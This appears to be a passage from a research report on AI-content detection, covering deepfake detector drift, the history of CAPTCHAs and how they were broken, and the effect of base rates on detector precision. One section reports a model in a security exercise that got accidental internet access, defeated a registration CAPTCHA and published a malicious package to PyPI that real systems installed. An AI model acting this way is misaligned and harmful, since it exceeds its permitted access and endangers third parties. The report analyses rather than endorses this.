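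Commercial and retrained detectors did much better. The researchers tested the December 2024 versions of 22 commercial models. They also retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. The table shows the best AUROC in each group.

| Medium | Open-source, unchanged | Open-source, retrained | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
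| Audio | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

No commercial model reached 90% accuracy. The best results were 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio figure may be inflated, because the labellers sometimes used commercial audio detectors to help identify fakes. Chandra and colleagues argue that a good detector should reach 90%, since their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items they checked. That agreement suggests the material was not too ambiguous to judge, though it doesn't prove the labellers were right.

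New generators explain only part of the fall. Users submitted items because they found them hard to judge, so the collection is probably more difficult than an average sample of deepfakes. It also contains background music, many languages and videos in which only one of several faces is fake, all of which reduced accuracy. The clearest sign of drift is in videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator. Before retraining, two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on these than on other videos. Retraining on a collection that included diffusion videos narrowed the gap to 5.4%.

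### Generators from 2025 and 2026

A test with matched videos can separate the effect of a new generator from changes in subject matter. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) took 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. An AI model wrote a description of each clip, and the researchers gave the descriptions to seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. For the three open-source generators, they also made versions that started from the first frame of the real clip. They compared the resulting 2,420 fakes with the real clips at the same length and resolution, without sound.

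Nine recent detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a dataset published in 2019, had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of manipulated faces. On the new videos, the same detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.70. DFD-FCG, the best detector on the older type of fake, fell from 0.94 to 0.50.

The averages combine very different scores for different generators. A detector called PwTF-DVD scored 0.93 on videos that Wan 2.2 had made from text, but only 0.27 on those from Google's Veo 3.1. Another, Effort, scored 0.14 on Grok Imagine, meaning that in 86% of pairs it rated the real video as more likely to be fake. Perhaps the flaws it had learned to look for are now more common in ordinary footage than in generated video. Reversing its verdicts would improve its score on Grok Imagine but worsen it on videos that HunyuanVideo had made from text, where it scored 0.69.

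These detectors learned mainly from manipulated faces, while the new videos are entirely synthetic, so the test reflects both a different type of fake and newer software. But fakes made with newer face-manipulation software can also be hard to detect. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), the average AUROC across a group of detectors ranged from 0.79 on one recent face generator to 0.39 on FaceFusion, a face-swapping program.

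The new generators leave traces, even where people can't see them. In an experiment by Shykula and colleagues, volunteers correctly identified 76% of the real clips but only 53% of the fakes. They did worst on videos that LTX 2.3 had made from a starting frame, catching only 25%. They called real clips fake about as often, so they were probably guessing. Three of the detectors reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the same videos.

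### Live video calls

In 2024, CNN reported that a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. Detection results on recorded clips may not carry over to such calls, where the detector has to work in real time on compressed video. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks provide little evidence about how detectors perform with other generators, platforms and communication channels. It adds that a correct detection is useful only if it stops the victim from being deceived.

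One method for live calls tracks where the caller is looking. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports 82.52% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.88 on conversations recorded with two real-time deepfake programs. The researchers trained and tested their detector on both programs, so they did not measure how well it would work on calls faked with a third. They also warn that it might wrongly flag people with strabismus (misaligned eyes) or social differences that affect gaze.

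On a call, the other person can also ask for something the software may struggle with, such as an unusual movement. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) evaluates such checks against real-time face swaps, and its title suggests that some work better than others. Drift affects these checks too, because a request that defeats today's software may be easy for the next version.

### How much retraining recovers

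Retraining can restore some of the lost performance. If a detector's AUROC was A₀ on its original test, A₁ on newer fakes and A₂ after retraining, the share of the loss that it has recovered is:

(A₂ − A₁) / (A₀ − A₁)

The table applies this to the best retrained detector for each medium in the 2024 collection, and to GenD-PE, which Shykula and colleagues retrained separately on three of the new video generators.

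| Detector and new training data | A₀ | A₁ | A₂ | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT, 2024 videos | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 58% |
| P3, 2024 audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 81% |
| NPR, 2024 images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 44% |
| GenD-PE, HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.899 | 0.760 | 0.823 | 45% |
| GenD-PE, Wan 2.2 | 0.899 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 4% |
| GenD-PE, LTX 2.3 | 0.899 | 0.760 | 0.723 | −27% |

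The shares are rough because the original and newer tests differ in difficulty. Other detectors gained less from retraining than the best ones did. The image detector UFD, for example, had an AUROC of 0.56 both before and after.

The HunyuanVideo result is the most encouraging for defenders. After training on fakes from that generator alone, GenD-PE improved from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1. Some new generators therefore seem to share traces, and a defender may not need examples from all of them. But the same retraining left the score on Kling 3.0 almost unchanged and reduced it from 0.87 to 0.67 on LTX 2.3 videos made from a starting frame. A defender would not have known in advance which generator to train on. Each retraining used only 71 fakes, so a larger effort might recover more.

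Training on many generators at once should help, because traces that the generators share then become more useful to the network than traces only one of them leaves. UniGADD, the deepfake detector described earlier, lost only about nine percentage points of accuracy on generators left out of its training. The 2024 test also suggests that training data matters. Chandra and colleagues suspect that better data is the main reason the commercial detectors did better, since open-source detectors nearly matched them on audio and video after retraining. However, none of these comparisons changed only the number of generators, so they can't show how much variety alone contributes.

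There is much less evidence on how long the gains last. The retrained detectors in the 2024 study were tested on other material from the same year, so the results don't show how they would perform on material from 2025. The release dates in Shykula and colleagues provide a little evidence. HunyuanVideo 1.5 came out in November 2025, and the detector retrained on it scored at least 0.93 on the three generators released in December and January. It scored 0.70 on Kling 3.0, released in February, and 0.67 and 0.82 on the two kinds of video from LTX 2.3, released in March. Five generators are too few to tell whether the gains were fading with time or whether Kling and LTX leave different traces.

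## What happened to CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that website visitors solve to show they are human, such as typing distorted letters or picking out traffic lights. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Researchers have attacked CAPTCHAs and published their success rates for more than twenty years, and these results are the longest public record of how a human-or-machine test fares as machines improve.

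### A test built on an unsolved problem

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early CAPTCHA called Gimpy in 2000, according to 凤凰网's article *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026). Gimpy displayed overlapping, distorted words that people could read but software of the time mostly could not.

In 2003, Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford turned this idea into a formal definition with three parameters, α, β and η. At least a share α of people must pass the test with a probability above β. Any program that passes with a probability above η must be usable to solve a hard AI problem. They called a problem hard if no existing program could solve it and AI researchers agreed that a solution would be difficult to find.

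Von Ahn and colleagues saw either outcome as good. As long as nobody breaks the CAPTCHA, websites can tell people from programs, and if somebody does break it, AI has advanced. They had an adaptive adversary in mind from the start, and wanted a CAPTCHA to remain secure even when the attacker knows exactly how it works, apart from the random numbers used to generate each puzzle.

The definition of a CAPTCHA depends on what current programs can't do, so a test that meets it today may not meet it as programs improve. The definition also doesn't rule out a program passing a real CAPTCHA through a shortcut, without solving the hard problem behind it, or an attacker paying a person to solve the puzzle.

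### Distorted text

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, published a successful attack the same year. Their program identified the single word in EZ-Gimpy, a simpler version that Yahoo used, 92% of the time. The full version required three correct words from a cluttered picture, and the program succeeded 33% of the time.

A CAPTCHA that stops two attempts out of three doesn't keep a program out, because the program can request another puzzle each time it fails. If it passes with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average, which is about three for Gimpy.

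In their 2011 study of text CAPTCHAs, Elie Bursztein, Matthieu Martin and John Mitchell considered a CAPTCHA broken if a program could solve at least 1% of its puzzles. By that standard, a CAPTCHA with a 99% detection rate is broken. A program that makes 100,000 attempts will still get through about 1,000 times.

Their own program broke 13 of 15 CAPTCHAs from popular websites, including those of eBay and Wikipedia. It cut the picture into separate letters and then recognised each one. It failed on Google's own CAPTCHA and on reCAPTCHA, which Google had bought, because both crowded the letters together so that the program couldn't find the boundaries.

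That protection lasted about two more years. In 2013, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google described a neural network they had built to read house numbers in Street View photographs. It read the whole number at once, without first separating the characters, which is the step that crowded letters disrupt. The same approach solved 99.8% of puzzles in reCAPTCHA's hardest category of text.

This was close to what von Ahn and colleagues had predicted, since a useful advance in AI broke a CAPTCHA as a by-product. But other successful attacks are much weaker evidence of progress in AI. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences solved a puzzle that involves rotating part of a photograph into place. Their script used circle-detection mathematics from the 1970s, took 0.006 seconds and got all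 ten test puzzles right. The small survey agents had found a similar shortcut when they read the answers to image questions from file names.

### People who solve puzzles for money

Attackers have always been able to pay people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of waiting for AI to improve. In 2010, Marti Motoyama and colleagues found services that sold CAPTCHA solutions for about $1 per 1,000. The customer's program forwarded each puzzle to a worker, usually in a low-wage country, and submitted the worker's answer.

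When paid workers solved CAPTCHAs for bots, a correct answer still showed that a person had solved the puzzle, but not that a person was using the site, which was what site owners wanted to know. Making the puzzles harder for software didn't help, because paid workers could solve anything that ordinary visitors could. Even a CAPTCHA that no program could read might not have stopped anyone who had a little money to pay workers.

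A rough calculation shows how little the workers could earn. People take about 12.5 seconds on average to solve a text CAPTCHA, according to Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. At that speed, a worker solves:

3,600 / 12.5 = 288 puzzles an hour

At $1 per 1,000, these would bring in about $0.29, even if the service kept nothing. Practised workers are probably faster, but the business depended on very low wages.

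Software now does part of this work. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that AI solvers rival human workers at the major services. The seven services the paper examined charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 solutions, or at most half a cent per puzzle. Estimates of the market's size are very uncertain, ranging from $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year.

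Because the services publish their prices, CAPTCHAs are unusually easy to describe in terms of the adaptive rate A(B), the lowest detection rate an adversary can achieve with budget B. For most detectors, nobody knows what evasion costs. Against most picture puzzles, half a cent per attempt is enough to bring A(B) close to zero.

### Picture puzzles and background scores

After distorted text failed, Google introduced the "I'm not a robot" checkbox in 2014. Visitors who seemed suspicious also had to pick out the right images from a grid. Within two years, researchers at Columbia University had built a program that solved about 70% of these grids. This was another attack that relied partly on a shortcut, in this case Google's reuse of images.

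Searles and colleagues later compared people and programs on several kinds of CAPTCHA. They had 1,400 participants solve 14,000 puzzles in total, and took the figures for programs from the best attacks in earlier research.

| CAPTCHA | People: accuracy | People: seconds | Programs: accuracy | Programs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 71–85% | 3.1–4.9 | 100% | 1.4 |
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 9–15.3 | 99.8% | under 1 |
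| reCAPTCHA images | 81% | 15–26 | 85% | 17.5 |
| hCaptcha images | 71–81% | 18–32 | 98% | 14.9 |
| Geetest slider | – | 28–30 | 96% | 5.3 |

If a failed puzzle counts as a flag, hCaptcha had a detection rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 19 to 29%. It flagged humans more often than bots, so a website could have separated them better by blocking the visitors who passed.

The comparison is less fair than it looks in the table, because people and programs attempted different puzzles. Searles and colleagues also had no answer key for distorted text, so they measured how often at least two of the three people who saw a puzzle gave the same answer. Agreement rose from 50–84% to 73–93% when they ignored capitalization.

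The checkbox figures of 71 to 85% match the share of participants whom Google let through without showing them images. Clicking a box is easy, so the figures seem to measure how often Google trusted a person. The evidence that programs outperform people is clearest for hCaptcha. For reCAPTCHA's images, the gap is only about four percentage points.

Google began to drop the puzzle in 2018 with reCAPTCHA v3, which monitors visitors in the background and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Ousat and colleagues looked for four major anti-bot services on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found at least one of the services on 35,786 sites. Two-thirds of those sites used v3.

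In the researchers' tests, solving services defeated nearly all of the puzzles but passed reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time on average, because v3 relied on browser and account signals that a purchased answer doesn't include. Attackers can acquire those signals too, and AI agents that v3 had rejected got through once the researchers supplied the signals.

Even without that step, a 23% success rate is far above the 1% at which Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell considered a CAPTCHA broken. At the average rate, an attacker would need about four purchases for each pass. Background scoring has made attacks more expensive, but it has not restored a test that only people can pass.

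### Two reports from September 2026

On 7 September 2026, Sharif Shameem of OpenAI showed the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, completing all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. According to 雷峰网's *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！*, the early levels involve familiar tasks such as image recognition, while later ones include parking a car, keeping a rhythm and solving logic puzzles.

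The same week, journalists picked up a different story from a report by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. According to the report, one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, was taking part in a security exercise that was meant to be offline, but a configuration error gave it access to the internet. The model set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an account, and the registration page had a CAPTCHA.

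The model struggled with CAPTCHAs for a long time. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that pages 45 to 140 of the transcript describe the model's attempts to build a CAPTCHA solver, and that it was stuck again from page 480 to page 505. In one puzzle, it had to find the shape that didn't match the others, and it repeatedly went over the same images without settling on an answer. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) compared the two reports and concluded, "It's hard to know what to believe right now."

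The reports conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Claude also passed in the end. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude had learned to solve the image tests but kept being rejected because it reasoned for more than two minutes and the security token expired. Once it answered faster, it got through, registered an account and published three versions of the package, which 15 real systems installed. A tester counting individual attempts would have given this CAPTCHA a high detection rate, even though one successful attempt was enough to get the package onto PyPI.

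Neither report gives a success rate, and Shameem's video shows only one complete run. OpenAI has not described the full set-up, so it is unclear whether Astra worked only from images of the screen or could also read the page's code. The game also allows repeated attempts on at least some levels. One reader of Schneier's blog was stuck on level 4, where players must select the squares containing a vegetable, and another replied that he had found the answer by trial and error. A live website may allow fewer attempts and less time, and it can check the visitor's browser and network connection during the puzzle.

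Astra was also released after Anthropic first disclosed the Claude incident in July, and it is unusually good at the things that held Claude back. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, Astra scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes on simulated computer tasks that took Sol about 75.

Recognising the right object and clicking on it are separate skills. In the Bern study, models had to click on the one ring with a gap in it, and they mostly failed, although their explanations were sometimes correct. One model accurately described the target as a cyan ring in the lower central area but could not give coordinates precise enough to click it. In another puzzle, Grok found the insects in a grid of nine pictures but misnumbered the squares. When the researchers switched on Grok's reasoning mode,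 its performance went from almost useless to nearly perfect.

Extra reasoning doesn't always help, though. On the rotation puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got 7 out of 10 right. The researchers then gave the models their script, which runs in 0.006 seconds. GPT-4o and Grok, which had each solved only one puzzle unaided, accepted its answers and scored 10 out of 10. Gemini rejected the script's answers on some puzzles and lost a fifth of its score.

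Because agents' abilities are this uneven, a single demonstration is poor evidence of what they can or can't do. A website that used the odd-shape puzzle because Claude had found it difficult would be relying on the weaknesses of one model in one set-up. Astra's 48 levels likewise don't show that it would pass every CAPTCHA on a live site, particularly one that gives little weight to the answer.

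### Why websites kept using them

Researchers broke individual CAPTCHAs quickly. Mori and Malik beat Gimpy about three years after its introduction, and the Columbia team beat Google's image grids after about two. But websites often kept using a CAPTCHA long after researchers had broken it. According to 凤凰网, Wikipedia replaced its distorted text only in 2026, 15 years after Bursztein and colleagues' program defeated it.

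Using CAPTCHAs makes sense if the purpose is to make bulk abuse more expensive. At current prices, solving the CAPTCHAs needed to open 10 million fake accounts costs between $1,000 and $50,000. A spammer who expects to earn a hundredth of a cent from each account may give up, while a ticket tout who expects to earn $50 from each will hardly notice the cost.

CAPTCHAs also burden ordinary users, often more than they burden attackers. At 12.5 seconds each, 1,000 text puzzles take people about three and a half hours, while an attacker can buy 1,000 solutions for $5 or less. In a follow-up experiment by Searles and colleagues, 30% of the people who started did not finish, even though they were being paid to solve CAPTCHAs. Some may have left for reasons unrelated to the CAPTCHAs.

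Some newer CAPTCHAs take users less time than older ones did, and others take more. An earlier study measured an average of 9.8 seconds for distorted text, not far below the later 12.5. The checkbox then cut the time to a median of 3.7 seconds for people Google trusted, while some newer puzzles took 18 to 42 seconds. The burden has therefore shifted towards people the system flags as suspicious, perhaps because they use an unusual browser or block tracking.

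Background scores need no effort from most visitors but require them to accept monitoring. People who refuse it may end up with weaker protection. The sites in the Bern study use simple geometric puzzles because many of their visitors switch off JavaScript to avoid tracking, which also prevents the sites from observing mouse movements. Google seems to be trying more demanding tests too. 凤凰网 reports that in June 2026 Google introduced a test that asks users to make hand gestures in front of a camera, and that it has tested another that involves scanning a code with a phone.

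Some researchers think CAPTCHAs are already too much of a burden. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) followed more than 3,600 people who encountered reCAPTCHA v2 on a real website over 13 months, and concluded that this and similar technology should be withdrawn. A website owner might disagree, because the abuse a CAPTCHA prevents is much harder to measure than the time it wastes.

### What the record says about other detectors

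The history of CAPTCHAs is good evidence that a test can fail quickly if it depends on something machines can't do yet. Attention checks in surveys and requests for unusual movements on video calls are tests of this kind. CAPTCHAs are weaker evidence about detectors that look for traces, such as a cursor that jumps or a favourite phrase, because a more capable model doesn't necessarily leave fewer traces. Claude for Chrome passed every CAPTCHA and filter it encountered, but a classifier could still recognise it.

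CAPTCHAs are also unusually easy to practice against. Anyone can request thousands of puzzles, find out within seconds whether each answer was right and use the results to improve a program. A survey company can keep its verdicts secret and remove suspicious responses weeks later, so an attacker learns much less from each attempt. Students who can check a draft with the detector their university uses get feedback more like the CAPTCHA attacker's.

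The consequences of being caught matter just as much. A program that fails a CAPTCHA can try again, so a 1% success rate was enough to count as a break. A student whose essay is flagged may face a misconduct hearing, and a fraudster whose video call arouses suspicion may lose the victim for good. A detector that catches 90% of cases could be useful in both situations, but it would be almost worthless against a program that can retry without limit or penalty.

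A website can tolerate many false positives because a visitor whom Google wrongly suspects usually loses only half a minute on a picture puzzle. A university needs a much lower false positive rate because a false accusation is more serious.

The published record may also make CAPTCHAs look weaker than they were. Researchers can publish a successful attack much more easily than a failed one, and a paper's date doesn't show when, or whether, criminals began using the method. The record could instead make CAPTCHAs look stronger than they were, because a solving service has no reason to announce that it can pass a test nobody else has broken.

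## How rare agents change what a flag means

When people greatly outnumber agents, a detector that wrongly flags only one person in 100 can still be wrong about most of the cases it flags, because 1% of the people can outnumber all of the agents. Anyone who acts on a flag, by excluding a survey response or accusing a student, needs to know what share of flags are correct (the detector's precision) at the base rate of agents they face.

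### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Among all cases, a share b × d are correct flags and a share (1 − b) × f are false ones, so:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is often easier to use as a ratio:

correct flags / false flags = b / (1 − b) × d / f

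The first factor depends on where someone uses the detector, and the second on the detector's two error rates. Since d can't exceed 1, correct flags outnumber false ones only if f is less than b / (1 − b), which is close to the base rate b when agents are rare.

Security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two break-ins affecting about 20 of them. Even if a detector catches every break-in, it needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at the stricter false positive rate reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

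Axelsson also cites research suggesting that most power station and factory operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. A detector with low precision may therefore catch an intruder and still achieve nothing, because nobody looks at the alarm.

### A survey with few agents

The clean result in Prolific's test of its bot check still allows a false positive rate of up to about 2.4%. Suppose that a researcher collects 10,000 responses, that 1% come from agents, and that the check catches every agent. At a false positive rate of 2.4%, it flags 100 agents and 0.024 × 9,900 ≈ 238 people:

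100 / (100 + 238) ≈ 30%

About 70% of the flagged responses would come from people, even though the detector caught every agent in its test. The table gives the precision for other combinations, again with perfect detection.

| Base rate | False positive rate 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99% | above 99.9% |
| 10% | 82% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 63% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 14% | 71% |

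The last column comes from real use on Prolific. *Introducing authenticity checks* (Haycraft Mee, 2026) reports that the bot check has examined more than a million submissions there and flagged 0.04% of them. That 0.04% includes any false flags, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.04% unless agents are very common on the platform. This is far better evidence than finding no false flags among 125 people, and it suggests that the 2.4% figure is much too high for Prolific's own participants.

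The flag rate alone doesn't show the check's precision, the share of flags that come from agents. A million submissions would produce about 400 flags, and all of them could come from agents, or all from people with unusual browsers. Haycraft Mee tells customers that a flag from this check is "correct 100% of the time based on our testing", but half of the sessions in that test came from agents.

Missed agents do little damage to a survey when agents are rare. If agents make up 1% of responses and the detector catches only half of them, the remaining sample is still about 99.5% human. Flagging humans as agents may matter more to a researcher who excludes every flagged response, particularly if the people excluded differ from the rest.

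### A university with many honest essays

Washington State University ended its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Its memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection* (2026), lists false positives among the reasons. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), which quotes the memo, the detector checked 148,547 pieces of work in the autumn term of 2024, and the university estimated that a 1% false positive rate would mean almost 1,485 false flags.

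That estimate treats every piece of work as honest. A fuller calculation needs a detection rate and a base rate. Times Higher Education's *Turnitin announces AI detector with '97 per cent accuracy'* reports that when Turnitin launched the detector in 2023, it claimed to identify 97% of text from ChatGPT and GPT-3 with a false positive rate below 1%. Turnitin's early data are probably the best guide to the base rate. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reports that the tool marked 10.3% of 65 million papers as at least 20% AI-written, and 3.3% as at least 80%. Habits have changed since then, so the table uses three base rates for Washington State's 148,547 pieces of work, with d = 97% and f = 1%.

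| Share written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14,409 | 1,337 | 92% |
| 2% | 2,882 | 1,456 | 66% |
| 0.5% | 720 | 1,478 | 33% |

The number of false flags barely changes, because nearly all the work is honest in every row, but the chance that a flagged student is guilty does change. Even a precision of 92% would mean more than 1,300 false flags in one term.

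Evasion makes this worse for honest students. If students who use AI learn to disguise it and the detection rate drops to 20%, the first row has 2,971 correct flags and the same 1,337 false ones, so precision falls from 92% to 69%.

A flag alone is also a poor basis for a case. Token Runner, citing the memo, reports that a third of the AI cases that reached Washington State's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. This figure is not a false positive rate, since some of those students may have used AI. Turnitin advises against using its detector as the sole basis for action against a student.

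### Which students the detector wrongly flags

An overall false positive rate of 1% can hide much higher rates for some students. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) reports that seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reproduces the results, links the errors to perplexity, since the essays that all seven detectors misjudged had unusually predictable wording. The detectors wrongly flagged fewer of the non-native essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified them.

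The 61% comes from early detectors and a small sample, so it is a poor estimate for current products. Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites later work in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native writers.

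However, style still affects many detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English editing, which changes the style but not the author. Editing raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered those from others, and the change was large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13. A university therefore can't assume that its detector has the bias Liang and colleagues found, or that it has none. Autistic students also report false accusations, but the evidence for this group is mostly anecdotal.

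An invented example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose that one honest essay in ten comes from a group with a false positive rate of 5%, and that the rate for everyone else is 0.56%. The overall rate is:

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% ≈ 1%

The detector meets its published false-positive rate overall, but half of its false flags fall on a tenth of the students. If AI writes 10% of the essays in each group and the detector catches 97% of them, a flag is correct 68% of the time for that tenth and 95% of the time for the other students.

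Repeated testing increases a student's risk of a false flag. A student who hands in 40 honest pieces of work, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33% chance of at least one. In practice, a student's essays share a style, so false flags will probably cluster on fewer people. A second flag against the same student is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, because the style that caused the first could easily have caused the second.

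### Why precision from a test does not carry over

Some companies publish precision directly. But precision depends on the mix of human and machine-made cases in the test, and the buyer's mix is likely to be different, so the buyer will probably still need to recalculate it.

Prolific has a second check for people who use an AI model to write their free-text answers. Haycraft Mee gives its precision as 98.7% and its false positive rate as 0.6%, but not its detection rate or the share of AI-assisted answers in the test. The two published figures narrow down the possibilities. A precision of 98.7% means about 76 correct flags for each false one, so:

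b / (1 − b) × d / 0.006 ≈ 76, which gives b / (1 − b) × d ≈ 0.456

If AI-assisted answers made up 31% of the test, the check caught all of them, but if they made up half, it caught only 45.6%. The share can't be much below 31%, because the detection rate would then have to exceed 100%. The next table shows the precision each case implies when AI-assisted answers are rarer than in the test.

| AI-assisted share in the survey | If d = 100% | If d = 45.6% |
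|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 95% | 89% |
| 1% | 63% | 43% |

The same article tells customers that the check is right 98.7% of the time when it flags an answer. This may be roughly true when a third or more of a survey's answers involve AI, but not when hardly anyone uses it. The article also recommends reminding participants not to use AI, which cut AI use by 61% in Prolific's tests. Such reminders are sensible, but they lower precision. If the share of AI-assisted answers falls from 10% to 3.9% and the check catches all of them, precision falls from 95% to 87% because there are fewer of them to find.

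Loose terminology can hide the problem. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, puts the detector's "sentence-level false positive rate" at around 4% and describes it as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written. That is one minus precision, not a false positive rate. The 4% figure can't apply to every essay, because every highlighted sentence in an essay written entirely by a student is a mistake.

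### Counting agents that nobody caught

The calculations so far assume a known base rate. In surveys, estimates of the base rate usually come from detectors, which miss some agents and wrongly flag some people. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Rogan and Gladen, showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave a correction.

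The share of cases that a detector flags, q, is the sum of its correct and false flags:

q = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Solving for b gives b = (q − f) / (d − f). With specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, this becomes the usual form:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a detector flags 0.8% of responses and has a specificity of 99.4%. If it catches every agent, the true share is:

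(0.008 + 0.994 − 1) / (1 + 0.994 − 1) ≈ 0.2%

If it catches only 5% of agents, the true share is:

(0.008 + 0.994 − 1) / (0.05 + 0.994 − 1) ≈ 4.5%

The same 0.8% could therefore come from one agent in 500 responses or one in 22. Without separate evidence that the detector catches most agents, a low flagged share does not show that agents are rare.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues stress in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the error rates must hold in the population under study, not just in the test that produced them. They also show how uncertain the corrected share can be. In their example, 5.3% of pregnant women in a health survey tested positive for HIV, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The standard error, 3.7 percentage points, was larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity came from only 32 people. The formula sometimes gives a share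 below 0% or above 100%, which means the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

### Estimates of agents in surveys

Two 2026 studies compared survey platforms and got very different results. The Prolific-funded study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Its environment check flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and at most 1% everywhere else. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested respondents on seven platforms and reports that 6% to 41% failed its tests for AI agents, depending on the platform. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the rates were 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk.

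The table applies the correction to both. It uses a false positive rate of 0% for the environment check, as in Prolific's test, and 2.4% for the other study, the share of people taking the tests in person who failed them.

| Sample | Flagged | True share if d = 100% | If d = 50% | If d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific-funded study, highest rate outside MTurk | 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Prolific-funded study, MTurk at its highest | 16% | 16% | 32% | 80% |
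| Seven-platform study, Prolific | 6% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Seven-platform study, CloudResearch | 10% | 8% | 16% | 43% |
| Seven-platform study, MTurk | 40% | 39% | 79% | impossible |

Neither study measured its detection rate against agents that strangers had sent into surveys, so nobody knows which column is closest.

Gordon, the lead author of the Prolific-funded study, told Retraction Watch why he thought AI agents were rare. The flagged responses were inconsistent, showed poor comprehension and seemed dishonest, much like those from the simple scripts that have troubled online surveys for decades. By contrast, the three AI agents his team ran through the survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), makes the same argument and concludes that the threat is still more hypothetical than empirical.

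The comparison is good evidence that most of the flagged cases were not modern AI agents. It is much weaker evidence about the unflagged ones. If real agents answer better than people, any that got past the environment check would have looked like excellent participants. The argument that few agents were missed therefore rests on the environment check, the six behavioural indicators that backed it up, and the difficulty of getting an agent into a panel that verifies identities. But a verified participant could still hand the survey to an agent.

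The seven-platform study has the opposite weakness. People who take a test in person, probably with a researcher nearby, may pay more attention than people at home. If 6% of ordinary online participants would fail the tests through carelessness, the corrected share of agents on Prolific is zero. The study itself concludes that some platforms seem to have a low rate of agents.

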